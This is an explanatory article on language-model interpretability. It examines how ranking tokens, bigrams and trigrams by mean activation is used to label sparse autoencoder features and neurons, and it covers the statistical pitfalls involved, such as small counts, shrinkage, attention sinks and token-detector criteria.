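# Ranking tokens, bigrams and trigrams by mean activation: what it shows about a language model's features

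## Features, activations and the habit of reading top tokens

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and estimates the next small piece of it. To do this, it computes thousands of internal numbers for every piece, and nobody decided in advance what those numbers should stand for. Interpretability researchers try to find out, often by listing the words or phrases on which a component inside the model is most active on average. If a component's list begins with *bridge*, *tunnel* and *ferry*, a researcher might label it "transport" without checking further. Whether that label is right depends partly on where the numbers come from.

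### Tokens and the residual stream

The pieces of text, called tokens, may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Some are smaller than a character, and many Arabic letters take up two tokens each. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and stores one vector, the embedding, for each of them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the computation as a series of additions. Every position in the text starts with the embedding of its token, and a stack of layers adds further vectors to it. The running total at a position is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns that total into a logit, a raw score, for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

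Each layer adds to the residual stream twice. First, at each position, the attention block takes in a weighted mixture of the residual streams at that position and all earlier ones. Then the feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each position separately. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the same division of labour. Attention is therefore the only way a token can affect the internal state at another position, and that position must come later.

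In the sentence "After paying in the cheque at the bank, she rowed across the river and tied up at the far bank," both occurrences of *bank* begin with the same embedding (some models also add a marker of position). A few layers later they differ, because attention has mixed *paying* and *cheque* into the first and *rowed* and *river* into the second. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the same word in *Understanding AI from the Inside* to point out that one may need the surrounding sentence to tell which concept a word carries. In a model of this kind, only the preceding words can affect what is computed at *bank*, so in "the bank of the river", *river* comes too late to change it.

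The activation a researcher reads at *bank* therefore depends on every token up to and including *bank*. Researchers record it under *bank* because they measured it at that position. This is reasonable, but it makes it easy to forget that the activation also depends on the earlier tokens.

### Neurons and SAE features

The obvious numbers to look at are the activations of neurons, since the architecture supplies them. An MLP multiplies the residual stream at each position by a matrix and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, which gives the activation of one neuron at that position. But many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found a neuron in a small model that was active on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests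 and Korean text.

A popular explanation, superposition, is that the model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so it gives each concept its own direction in activation space, and any one neuron takes part in representing many concepts. Barez and colleagues still call this a hypothesis and note that neurons with mixed responses can also arise without it. The hypothesis gave researchers a reason to look for directions instead of neurons.

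The usual instrument for that is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the internal states of the first. Let $x$ be the residual stream at one position. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, the encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$:

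$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(w_i^{\mathrm{enc}} \cdot x + b_i^{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

The dot product measures how well $x$ matches the encoder's vector $w_i^{\mathrm{enc}}$ for that feature, the bias $b_i^{\mathrm{enc}}$ shifts the result, and ReLU replaces anything negative with zero. A feature is thus either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild the internal state from the features that are on:

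$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is feature $i$'s direction, and $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a constant. Training pushes $\hat{x}$ towards $x$ and penalises activation, so that only a few features are active at any position. The largest SAE in that study had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of them were active at a given token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's internal state.

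The encoder receives only $x$, without the identity of the token at that position or the text around it. A feature that is active on every *the* is therefore responding to something the internal states at those positions have in common. If it is active on only some occurrences of *the*, the difference must come from what attention brought in from earlier positions. Such features are common. In one of their SAEs, Bricken and colleagues counted over a hundred features that respond mainly to *the*, each in a different kind of context, such as mathematical prose. Ranking single tokens by mean activation would probably put *the* at the top of the list for every one of these features.

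In an even clearer example from computer code, Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It is active on `bar` if the preceding lines define `bar` as returning `x + y` or as calling another function that does the adding, but not if they define it as returning `x * y`. The token is the same each time, so the difference in activation comes from the preceding lines.

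### How people read a feature

An SAE's features have no names, and the most common way to name one is to look at the inputs that activate it most. This practice is older than SAEs. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, describe work from the 2010s in which researchers extracted the 20 five-word contexts that most activated each neuron, then worked out by hand what these had in common. Later work used whole sentences instead, with a parser to propose candidate concepts. The modern form is a page of text snippets where each token's colour shows how active the feature is on it.

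Nobody can read millions of such pages, so researchers ask a language model to describe each feature from its snippets. Bricken and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write an explanation, then predict activations on unseen text from that explanation alone, and scored how well the predictions matched the actual activations. Others have since extended the method to millions of features, or set up agents that propose an explanation, test it and revise it. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) translates a feature's decoder direction into words without using snippets.

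Explanations of this sort cost money, especially when checked thoroughly. Bricken and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 features over a single context of 4,096 tokens would cost $12,500 to $25,000 at 2023 rates. The explanations can also be very inaccurate. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports a feature whose published description was about mentions of climate change and its impacts, but which was active on more than 96% of all tokens. Explanations based on top examples are prone to this kind of error because those examples show only the strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons seem to have a single meaning until one inspects their weaker activations.

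A token list has several advantages over a page of top examples. To make one, a researcher records the feature's activation at every position in a corpus, averages it for each distinct token, and sorts the tokens by that average. The same procedure works for bigrams and trigrams, which are runs of two and three tokens. Running the corpus through the model takes a lot of compute, a drawback that Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) criticise in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. But any method based on activating inputs requires this step, and after it the list needs only arithmetic. Thirty lines can summarise thousands of positions. Because no person or model has to judge anything, two researchers with the same corpus and settings will get the same list, whereas two people reading coloured snippets may interpret them differently. The average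 also includes every occurrence of a token, even those that never appear among the top examples.

### What a list might be evidence for

Suppose a feature's list of top tokens begins with *wait*, *but* and *let*. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) mention that these words recur when models write out their reasoning step by step. A researcher could draw four different conclusions about the feature from this list.

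The most modest belief is about **where the feature is active**, namely that its average activation in this corpus is higher on these tokens than on others. This is close to what the researcher measured, but whether the token is usually *wait* when the feature is on is a separate question from whether the feature is usually on when the token is *wait*. Bricken and colleagues call these properties specificity and sensitivity, and a feature can have much more of one than of the other. Their best-known example is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Yet in the sample they examined, the feature stayed off at the very common prefix *al-*, where a different Arabic feature was on.

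The corpus also limits what top-activating examples can show about a neuron. In *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) studied a neuron tied to predicting the word *race*. They compared the five-word input that activated it most in a collection of image captions with one they constructed by optimisation. The top phrase from the captions was "finish line at a horse". The constructed input mixed horse riding with motorcycles and activated the neuron more strongly. Anyone who had searched only the captions would have thought the neuron was about horse racing.

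A stronger belief concerns **what suffices to activate the feature**. Put *wait* into a cake recipe: does the feature come on? The ranking cannot tell, because each *wait* in the corpus arrived with its own prefix, and the average runs over all those prefixes together. For the addition feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, *bar* alone would not do; the model also needs the definition. To find out about *wait* one has to change the text and measure again. (Work on circuits uses "sufficient" in another sense. There, as in the tests that Barez and colleagues set out, a group of components is sufficient if it can produce some behaviour of the model with everything else switched to reference values. Here the word is about the input, and whether a token is enough to turn a feature on.)

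Most people who read token lists want to know what the feature represents. A list containing *wait*, *but* and *let* might suggest "reasoning", or "second thoughts", or nothing beyond the words themselves. Ma and colleagues point out that these possibilities are hard to tell apart from the outside. A feature that merely detects *wait* would separate reasoning text from ordinary text very well, because the word is much more common in reasoning text. Amplifying the feature might also make the model write *wait* more often and so change the style of its answers. Both effects could occur even if the feature had nothing to do with reflecting or backtracking.

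A single feature may capture only part of a concept. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines a task that requires the model to keep track of people's names. The fifteen features most selective for names accounted for 30.7% of the variance in the internal state at the relevant position, while the full SAE accounted for 99.7%. The variance those fifteen features missed may or may not concern the same names. Saying that a feature "corresponds to" a concept leaves out how much of the concept it captures.

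Finally, a feature can be described by **its effect on the output**. An SAE is trained on the model's internal states, not its predictions, so a feature could in principle reflect patterns in the text that the model doesn't use, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. One way to check is to ablate the feature, which means subtracting its contribution from the internal state, running the rest of the model, and seeing which logits change. Another is to force the feature to a high value. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature that was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme. They noted that its consistent response to bugs was not evidence that it affected the output. When they held it at three times its maximum activation on a program with no bug, the model produced an error message.

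The text that activates a feature need not match the feature's effect on the model's output, and researchers have begun to score the two separately. *SAEExplainer* (2026) does this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions written from top-activating examples were generally better at predicting what activates a feature, while descriptions written from the tokens a feature promotes were generally better at predicting its effect on the model's text. Promoted tokens can also be ranked, and that list is easy to mistake for a ranking of the tokens on which the feature is active. One feature in their study is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. This makes sense because the feature promotes *war* where the next words might well be "trade war" or "bidding war". A ranking of the tokens on which it is active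 would show its connection to business.

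## How the ranking is computed and what the thresholds do

A mean-activation ranking needs only sums and divisions, but a few choices in that arithmetic affect which tokens reach the top. Take one feature and one corpus. Let $P_t$ be the set of positions at which token $t$ occurs, $n_t$ the number of those positions, and $f(p)$ the feature's activation at position $p$. The token's mean activation is

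$$\bar f(t) = \frac{1}{n_t}\sum_{p\in P_t} f(p)$$

Sorting the tokens by this value gives the ranking. Ma and colleagues use this formula for features that might relate to reasoning, and they average over reasoning text only. The mean includes every occurrence of a token, even those where the feature is off, so a token that only sometimes activates the feature gets a lower mean.

Their settings are a good reference point because they are fully specified. They sampled 1,000 texts and cut each to at most 64 tokens, giving at most 64,000 positions. For each feature, they listed the top 30 tokens with at least five occurrences, the top 20 bigrams with at least three, and the top 10 trigrams with at least two. They set the bigram and trigram minimums to control the variance from rare sequences, but all three minimums are low for that purpose.

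Bigrams and trigrams have an activation at each token, so ranking them also requires choosing which activation to use. Ma and colleagues write that they compute n-gram means "analogously" but do not specify which token's activation they use. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) attribute a neuron's activation at a position to the n-gram that ends there. This is the natural convention, since only the activation at the last token can depend on the whole n-gram.

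The convention changes which trigrams rank highly. Ma and colleagues describe a feature that is active on the word *I* in the phrase "First, I need to". If the researcher reads activations at the last token, the trigram "First, I" (the comma is a token) gets a high mean, while "I need to" may get a mean of zero. Averaging over all three positions instead gives each trigram a third of the activation at *I*. The rest of this section assumes activations are read at the last token.

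### Firing rate times strength

Since an SAE feature's activation is zero when the feature is off, the sum in the formula comes entirely from the positions where it is on. If there are $k_t$ of these, multiplying and dividing by $k_t$ gives

$$\bar f(t) = \frac{k_t}{n_t}\times\frac{1}{k_t}\sum_{\substack{p\in P_t\\ f(p)>0}} f(p) = r_t\, s_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the firing rate, the share of the token's occurrences on which the feature is active, and $s_t$ is the feature's average activation on those occurrences. A feature that activates at 2 on every *wait* and one that activates at 20 on one *wait* in ten both have a mean of 2, so the ranking gives them the same score. The first may depend only on the word, but the second must also depend on something earlier in the text.

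The identity also holds for SAEs that use JumpReLU, a variant of ReLU that sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Neuronpedia, a website, displays the features of one such SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B model. Neurons in Meta's OPT models, which Voita and colleagues studied, use an ordinary ReLU, so each neuron is either on or off. Some other models use functions that also produce small negative values, so researchers have to decide which activations count as on.

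This kind of analysis can leave out activation strength. Voita and colleagues recorded only whether each neuron was active, and counted a token as covered by a neuron if the neuron was active on at least 95% of the token's occurrences. This criterion depends only on $r_t$, so it doesn't distinguish strong activations from weak ones, but it also isn't distorted by a few extreme activations.

Multiplying the mean by the number of occurrences gives the token's activation mass:

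$$M_t = n_t\,\bar f(t) = n_t\, r_t\, s_t$$

The mean is the feature's average activation when the token is *wait*, and the mass is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on *wait*. A very common token can have a large mass despite a tiny mean, and someone who sees only the ranking will miss it.

### How a rare token gets to the top

The numbers in this example are invented. A feature is active on three tokens only, in a corpus of 64,000 positions.

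| Token | Occurrences | Firing rate | Strength | Mean | Mass | Share of mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hmm* | 6 | 50% | 20 | 10 | 60 | 1.6% |
| *wait* | 400 | 95% | 8 | 7.6 | 3,040 | 79.6% |
| *the* | 3,000 | 4% | 6 | 0.24 | 720 | 18.8% |

*Hmm* meets the minimum of five occurrences and ranks first because of three positions, though it has under 2% of the activation mass. Almost four fifths of the feature's activation falls on *wait*, but someone reading from the top might call it a feature for hesitation. A ranking by firing rate alone would have put *wait* first.

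The mean of 10 for *Hmm* is imprecise because it comes from only six activations, three zeros and three twenties. Each lies 10 away from the mean, so the sample variance is $6 \times 100 / 5 = 120$ and the standard deviation is about 10.95. Dividing by $\sqrt{6}$ gives a standard error of about 4.5. The same calculation for *wait* gives about 0.09. The two means differ by 2.4, roughly half the standard error for *Hmm*, so six occurrences are far too few to tell which token has the higher mean. The estimate of 4.5 is probably too low, because the formula assumes independent observations and two occurrences of *Hmm* in the same text share much of their preceding context.

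The standard error is also least reliable for n-grams with few occurrences, where it is needed most. Suppose a trigram occurs twice and the feature has an activation of 20 both times. The sample variance and the standard error are then both zero, which would suggest complete certainty from two observations.

Shrinkage deals with this better. The idea is to add to each token a fixed number $m$ of imaginary occurrences, all with the feature's average activation over the whole corpus, $\mu$:

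$$\tilde f(t) = \frac{n_t\,\bar f(t) + m\mu}{n_t + m}$$

In the example, $\mu$ is $3{,}820 / 64{,}000$, or about 0.06. With $m = 20$, the mean of *Hmm* falls from 10 to $(60 + 1.2)/26 \approx 2.4$, while the mean of *wait* falls only from 7.6 to $(3{,}040 + 1.2)/420 \approx 7.2$, so *wait* now ranks above *Hmm*. Two imaginary occurrences would also have reversed the order, but only narrowly.

A standard argument for choosing $m$ assumes that the true means of different tokens are normally distributed around $\mu$ with variance $\tau^2$, and that single activations are normally distributed around their token's true mean with variance $\sigma^2$. The best $m$ is then $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, so shrinkage should be stronger when activations are noisier and weaker when the true means differ more. SAE activations are mostly zeros and far from normally distributed, so this formula is at best a guide.

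Shrinkage can also rank a rare token too low. If the feature had been on at all six occurrences of *Hmm*, at strength 20, it might be a perfect detector of *Hmm*, yet the shrunken mean would be about 4.7, still behind *wait*. With $m = 20$, such a token would need twelve occurrences to overtake *wait*. That seems reasonable for a list that people will use to name the feature, but anyone looking for detectors of rare words would want a smaller $m$ or a larger corpus.

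*Hmm* was one token that I made up to have lucky numbers.

In a real ranking, sorting thousands of tokens brings those whose means are most inflated by chance to the top. Suppose another invented feature is active at strength 10 on a random 5% of positions, with no preference for any token. Its true mean is then 0.5 for every token. For a token with 3,000 occurrences, the measured mean will almost certainly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. For a token with five occurrences, there is about a 2.3% chance that the feature is active at least twice, which makes the measured mean 4 or more. If 1,000 tokens occur exactly five times, about 23 of them will have a measured mean at least eight times the true mean, enough to fill most of a list of 30.

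### What thresholds let through and what they remove

The same invented feature produces a worse list for trigrams. If a trigram occurs twice, the chance that the feature is on both times is 1 in 400. Among 2,000 such trigrams, about five will have a mean of 10, the highest possible value, and they will take half the places in a list of ten. Longer n-grams are rarer, so listing them requires a lower minimum count, which makes the trigram list the least reliable even though it looks the most specific.

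Two occurrences may also come from one document. A maths problem about a triangle will repeat the triangle's name, and a story problem will repeat a character's name. The two occurrences then share a topic, a style and much of the preceding text. Even occurrences in separate texts may not be independent. One of the datasets that Ma and colleagues used, s1K-1.1, contains 1,000 maths problems, and they drew on two different models' solutions to the same problems, so a trigram found in two texts could come from a single problem.

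A minimum number of occurrences can still let one document produce a list that looks meaningful. Suppose a feature is active throughout a document about beekeeping, for reasons unrelated to bees. Words such as *hive* and *brood* may occur five or six times there and nowhere else in the corpus, so they pass a threshold of five occurrences and get high means. The list then reflects the document's topic rather than what the feature responds to. Requiring an n-gram to appear in at least five different documents would exclude these words, and it is as easy to apply as the occurrence threshold.

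Higher thresholds remove real detectors along with the noise. In 64,000 positions, a minimum of five occurrences corresponds to a frequency of 1 in 12,800. A word with a frequency of 1 in 20,000 would occur about three times on average and reach five only about a fifth of the time. If a feature detects only that word, its list will usually consist of other tokens or be empty. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of tokens. At that rate, Arabic script would fill only about 83 of the 64,000 positions. These would be spread over many different tokens, few of which would occur five times, so the threshold would remove most of them.

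More text helps with both problems. Neuronpedia bases its pages for the Gemma-2-2B SAE on 36,864 prompts of 128 tokens, or about 4.7 million positions. The word with a frequency of 1 in 20,000 would occur about 236 times there. Voita and colleagues used over 5 million tokens for their n-gram analysis. Compute was probably not the obstacle for Ma and colleagues, who report that selecting features and running the injection tests took about an hour on a single GPU for one configuration. They could have gotten larger counts by keeping more than 64 tokens of each text.

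Errors in the ranking carry over to any test that uses it. Ma and colleagues insert top-ranked tokens into other text to see whether the feature activates. If *Hmm* reached the top by chance, inserting it will do little, and a feature that depends on *wait* may seem to depend on context. Noise in the ranking therefore tends to make such a test miss features that depend on specific tokens.

### The same problem in word association

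People who rank word pairs have long had a similar difficulty. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would if they were independent:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

PMI is biased towards rare pairs. If two words occur once each in a corpus of 64,000 tokens and are side by side, their PMI is $\log_2 64{,}000$, about 16. If two words occur 100 times each and always together, their PMI is $\log_2 640$, about 9.3. The frequent pair gets the lower score, but there is far more evidence for it. Minimum counts are a common remedy here as well.

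The connection to feature rankings is closer than an analogy. Let $u$ be the event that the feature is on and $v$ the token $t$. Then

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{on},t) = \log_2\frac{r_t}{r}$$

where $r$ is the feature's firing rate over the whole corpus. Since $r$ is the same for every token, sorting tokens by PMI gives exactly the same order as sorting them by firing rate.

PMI between words would favour rare pairs even if all the probabilities were known exactly, because the highest possible score rises as the words get rarer. With a single feature, by contrast, the highest possible score is $\log_2(1/r)$ for rare and common tokens alike, and a rare token is only more likely to reach it by chance. Mean activation is similar. A token's frequency does not affect its expected mean, but the measured means of rare tokens vary more, so those that are high by chance end up at the top of the list. A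 larger corpus would eventually correct this in a mean-activation ranking, but it would not stop PMI between words from favouring rare pairs.

### Bigrams that rank high because of their last token

A high-ranking bigram looks like evidence that the feature depends on a phrase. Often it is only evidence about the bigram's last token. Leaving aside the first position of each text, every occurrence of a token $v$ is also the end of some bigram $uv$. The token's mean is therefore a weighted average of the means of all bigrams that end in it:

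$$\bar f(v) = \sum_u \frac{n_{uv}}{n_v}\,\bar f(uv)$$

A token's mean activation is a weighted average of the means of the bigrams that end in it, so at least one of those bigrams must have a mean as high as the token's. Before any thresholds, the top bigram will therefore have at least as high a mean as the top token, and the top trigram at least as high a mean as the top bigram. Small counts widen the gap. Ma and colleagues rank each length of n-gram separately, which avoids comparing a trigram's mean with a token's, but the bigram list can still repeat the token list with different words in front. A feature that responds to *wait* regardless of context will have a bigram list full of entries like *but wait* and *so wait*, and a similar trigram list.

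The remedy is to compare each bigram with its own last token. In the same invented example, say *but wait* occurs 60 times with a mean of 7.7. The mean for *wait* is 7.6, so *but* makes practically no difference. Say *suppose the* occurs 40 times, and the feature is active on 36 of them at strength 6, which gives a mean of 5.4. The mean for *the* is only 0.24. The ordinary ranking puts *but wait* above *suppose the*, although only *suppose the* shows a clear effect of context. Sorting by the difference from the last token's mean would reverse their order.

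Shrinkage can also pull a bigram's mean towards the mean of its last token instead of the corpus average, so that a rare bigram's mean stays close to its last token's until there is enough evidence that the bigram differs. Adding 20 imaginary occurrences at 0.24, the mean for *the*, still leaves *suppose the* with a mean of about 3.7. A bigram ending in *the* that occurred only twice, with an activation of 20 each time, would drop to about 2.

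Even a large difference doesn't show what the feature depends on. The feature might be active on any word after *suppose*, in which case *suppose a* and *suppose that* should also have high means. Or it might be active on *the* throughout mathematical prose, where *suppose* is common. Testing this second possibility requires looking at *the* in mathematical text where *suppose* doesn't come before it.

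### Token concentration and token entropy

A list shows which tokens have the highest means but not how much of the feature's activation they cover. Ma and colleagues therefore also compute token concentration, the share of the feature's activation mass that falls on its top 30 tokens. If $T_{30}$ is the set of those tokens,

$$C = \frac{\sum_{t\in T_{30}} M_t}{\sum_t M_t}$$

They call a feature highly dependent on tokens if $C$ is above 0.5. In the revised version of their study, between 30% and 78% of the candidates met this threshold, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

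The top 30 in this definition are the tokens with the highest means, which are not necessarily the tokens with the most mass. In the invented example, using only the top token would give a concentration of 1.6%, because that token is *Hmm*, whereas ranking by mass would give 79.6%. A list of 30 has more room for both kinds of token, but if it includes many rare ones, the feature can still look less concentrated than it is.

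The opposite error occurs with features that are rarely active. A feature that is active at 25 positions in the corpus can be active on at most 25 different tokens. If all of them meet the minimum count, they all fit into the top 30 and concentration is 1, however varied they are. In a larger corpus, the same feature might be active on hundreds of different tokens, so concentration values from corpora of different sizes are hard to compare.

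Token entropy uses the whole distribution and has no cut-off at 30. Let $p_t = M_t/\sum_{t'} M_{t'}$ be the share of the mass that falls on token $t$. The entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

The entropy $H$ is zero if all the mass falls on one token and grows as the mass spreads out. Dividing it by its largest possible value, $\log_2 V$ for $V$ tokens, gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1. In the invented example, $H$ is about 0.81 bits. The normalised value depends heavily on what $V$ counts. If $V$ counts only the three tokens on which the feature is active, normalised entropy is 0.51, which looks fairly spread out. If $V$ counts all the distinct tokens in the corpus, say 5,000, it is 0.07. Ma and colleagues describe their measure in words without giving the divisor, so their values can be compared across layers within their study, as they do, but comparisons with other studies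 need care.

Neither measure accounts for context. A feature might be active on *the* only in mathematical prose, like some of those Bricken and colleagues counted. All of its mass falls on a single token, so its concentration is 1 and its entropy is 0, the same as for a feature that is active on every *the*. But knowing that the token is *the* isn't enough to predict whether the first feature is on. Low entropy means that a feature's activation falls on few tokens, but neither measure includes the firing rate, which is needed to tell whether those tokens are enough to turn the feature on.

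### Other choices that change the list

A tokeniser usually treats *wait*, *Wait* and *wait* with a space in front as different tokens. Voita and colleagues found that most of their token-detecting neurons respond to a group of such variants. One neuron in OPT-66b, for example, detects *weather* and *Weather*, each with and without a preceding space. In a ranking, these variants can take up four of the 30 places, and each has only part of the word's total count, so the rarer spellings may have noisy means or fall below the threshold. Merging the variants solves this if one adds up their activations and counts before dividing. Averaging the four means would give a spelling with five occurrences as much weight as one with 500. But merging hides any real difference between the variants, for example if a feature is active only on the capitalised *Wait* that begins a sentence.

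Many models add a special token at the beginning of every input. Nothing precedes it, so its internal state and the feature's activation on it are the same each time. In a corpus of 1,000 texts, it occurs 1,000 times and its mean activation has a standard error of zero. No frequency threshold will remove it. Voita and colleagues left it out of their analysis of token detectors because it accounts for the majority of activations in many neurons.

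Leaving out the special token may not be enough. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, a study of DeepSeek R1 by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes attention sinks, which are tokens with a far higher average activation than normal. The researchers usually see these at the very beginning of a model's response, but in R1 they found them towards the end of a stock opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95% of R1's English reasoning traces begin with "Okay,". Words in such positions will get high means for reasons that have little to do with the words themselves.

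This matters especially for short texts. Ma and colleagues mostly describe their texts as truncated to 64 tokens, which would normally mean keeping the beginning. A ranking from such texts largely reflects how reasoning traces open. Some of the traces in s1K-1.1 are by R1, but their own models were Gemma and Llama models, one of them trained on R1's output, and attention sinks may well be in different places in those models. Dropping the first ten tokens of every text would be a possible precaution, but at 64 tokens per text it would remove almost a sixth of the data.

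Voita and colleagues also found neurons whose activity depends on position and hardly at all on the words. Some are active only at the first few positions, whatever the text is about. If most texts in a corpus open with "Okay, so", the ranking for such a neuron will begin with *Okay* and *so*, and the neuron will look like a detector of conversational openings. Plotting its activation against position would reveal the mistake, but the token list doesn't include positions.

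One could also rank tokens by their maximum activation instead of their mean. This replaces a bias towards rare tokens with one towards common tokens, because a token that occurs 3,000 times has many more chances to produce an extreme value than one that occurs six times. The mean is better for describing how strongly the feature usually activates on a token, and the maximum for finding how strongly it can activate.

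Ma and colleagues select candidate features by taking the maximum activation in each text and comparing reasoning texts with ordinary ones, but they rank tokens by mean activation. A feature may therefore be selected because of one strong activation per text. If those peaks fall on 4% of the occurrences of a common word such as *the*, the mean for that word will be low, and the list of top tokens may leave out the word on which the feature was most active.

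## Neurons and features that respond to a single token

A list of top tokens describes a feature best when the feature responds to only one token. In 2023, Voita and colleagues looked for neurons like this in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, using text from encyclopedia articles, maths problems, forum posts and code.

### A test in both directions

To find token detectors, they first kept the neurons for which one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of all activations. Of those tokens, they then selected the ones on which the neuron was active at least 95% of the time. They called the neuron a token detector if the selected tokens alone still accounted for at least 95% of its activations.

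Let $A$ be the set of tokens that remain after the second step. As before, $r_t$ is the firing rate on token $t$ and $k_t$ is the number of its occurrences on which the neuron is on. A token detector satisfies

$$r_t \ge 0.95 \ \text{ for every } t\in A, \qquad \frac{\sum_{t\in A} k_t}{\sum_t k_t} \ge 0.95$$

If the token is in $A$, the neuron is almost certainly on, and if the neuron is on, the token is almost certainly in $A$.

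A high mean guarantees neither. The invented feature from the previous section was active on 3 occurrences of *Hmm*, 380 of *wait* and 120 of *the*. *Hmm* had the highest mean, but it is ruled out at the second step because the feature was active on only half of its occurrences. *Wait* narrowly passes that step, at 95%, but it accounts for only 380 of the 503 activations, or about 76%, so the feature fails. Someone who saw means of 7.6 for *wait* and 0.24 for *the* could easily mistake the feature for a detector of *wait*.

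The test ignores activation strength, so a neuron could pass even if its strongest activations all fell among the remaining 5%. As described, it also has no minimum count, so it is open to the same small-sample errors as a ranking. For example, a neuron that activated once in 5 million tokens, on a token that occurred only once, would pass.

In the 66-billion-parameter model, 5,351 of about 2.4 million neurons, or roughly 0.2%, qualified as token detectors. Some detect more than spelling variants, such as one that is active on *he*, *him* and *himself*. No layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but all layers together cover over 10,000, because each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it do not. Searching a single layer would therefore miss most of the tokens that have a detector.

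In the smaller OPT models, the number of detectors per layer rises over the first layers and then falls, whereas models with 13 billion parameters or more have many from the first layer. The 350-million-parameter model is an exception, since a few tokens do not account for its neurons' activations as they do in the other models. It normalises the residual stream after each block, while the others do so before, and Voita and colleagues suspect that this difference is the reason.

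### Phrases, and words in other models

As with single tokens, fewer bigrams or trigrams account for a neuron's activations in larger models. For trigrams, Voita and colleagues also ran the full test, using the same 95% thresholds but allowing up to 50 trigrams per neuron. Larger models again had more detectors, and the number of trigrams with a detector jumped at 30 billion parameters.

Some of these trigram detectors may instead detect rare words, much as a bigram can rank high because of its last token. A neuron that is active on every *ornithology* and nothing else would pass the trigram test if the word occurred 40 times in the corpus, because at most 40 different trigrams would end in it.

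OpenAI's GPT-2, like OPT, has token detectors. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting point. Across 100 million tokens, 1% to 5% of the neurons in one copy had close counterparts in the others. The most common type among these neurons was active almost exactly when the current token was a particular word or part of a word, and most neurons of this type were in the first two layers. Several neurons often responded to the same word but differed in their responses to its forms, such as *on* as a whole word and *on* as the beginning of a longer one. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that the embedding doesn't contain all the information the model needs about a token, and that early neurons add the rest.

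They also found neurons that respond to the previous token, for example when that token contains a comma. Ranking single tokens would be misleading for such a neuron, because the top tokens would be those that tend to follow commas. The comma itself would appear only in the bigram list.

### Counting single-token features

The largest study of this kind on SAE features is *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, July 2026), which analysed 3.9 million features from Neuronpedia. The features come from six models, ranging from GPT2-Small, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-2-9B.

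To find single-token features, they took the 20 top-activating tokens that Neuronpedia stores for each feature and computed two numbers. The gap ratio compares the highest activation $v_1$ with the second highest $v_2$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

For example, activations of 10 and 6 give a gap ratio of 0.4. Lexical purity is the share of the 20 places taken by the most frequent token, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing. If forms of *triangle* take 14 of the 20 places, purity is 0.7. A third criterion allows only complete words, defined as tokens that begin with a word boundary such as a space.

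The number of single-token features in GPT2-Small depends heavily on these criteria, as the counts from Cho and colleagues show:

| Minimum gap ratio | Minimum purity | Complete words only | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | No | 7,171 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | No | 4,227 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | Yes | 364 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | 148 |

They chose the version that gives 364 features. Most of the reduction comes from the complete-word rule, which removes 91% of the 4,227 features that meet the same numerical thresholds. The final count therefore depends at least as much on what they accept as a word as on how selective the features are.

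As a rough check, Neuronpedia's automatic explanations contain the top token itself for 64% of the 364 features, compared with 8% for other features. At the strictest setting, the share rises to 81%.

Unlike the two-way test, these criteria use only the strongest activations and don't measure how often the feature is on when the token occurs. They can also reject good detectors. A feature that is equally active on *weather* and *Weather* fails because its gap ratio is near zero, even though a neuron with the same behaviour could easily pass the test for OPT. The count also depends on the length of the stored list. When Cho and colleagues repeated the count with a newer export, they got 219 features with lists of 5 entries, 171 with 7 and 164 with 10.

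They report the 364 features as 1.48%, which is the count from all 12 layers divided by the 24,576 features of one layer. The 364 features are about 0.12% of the 294,912 features in all 12 layers.

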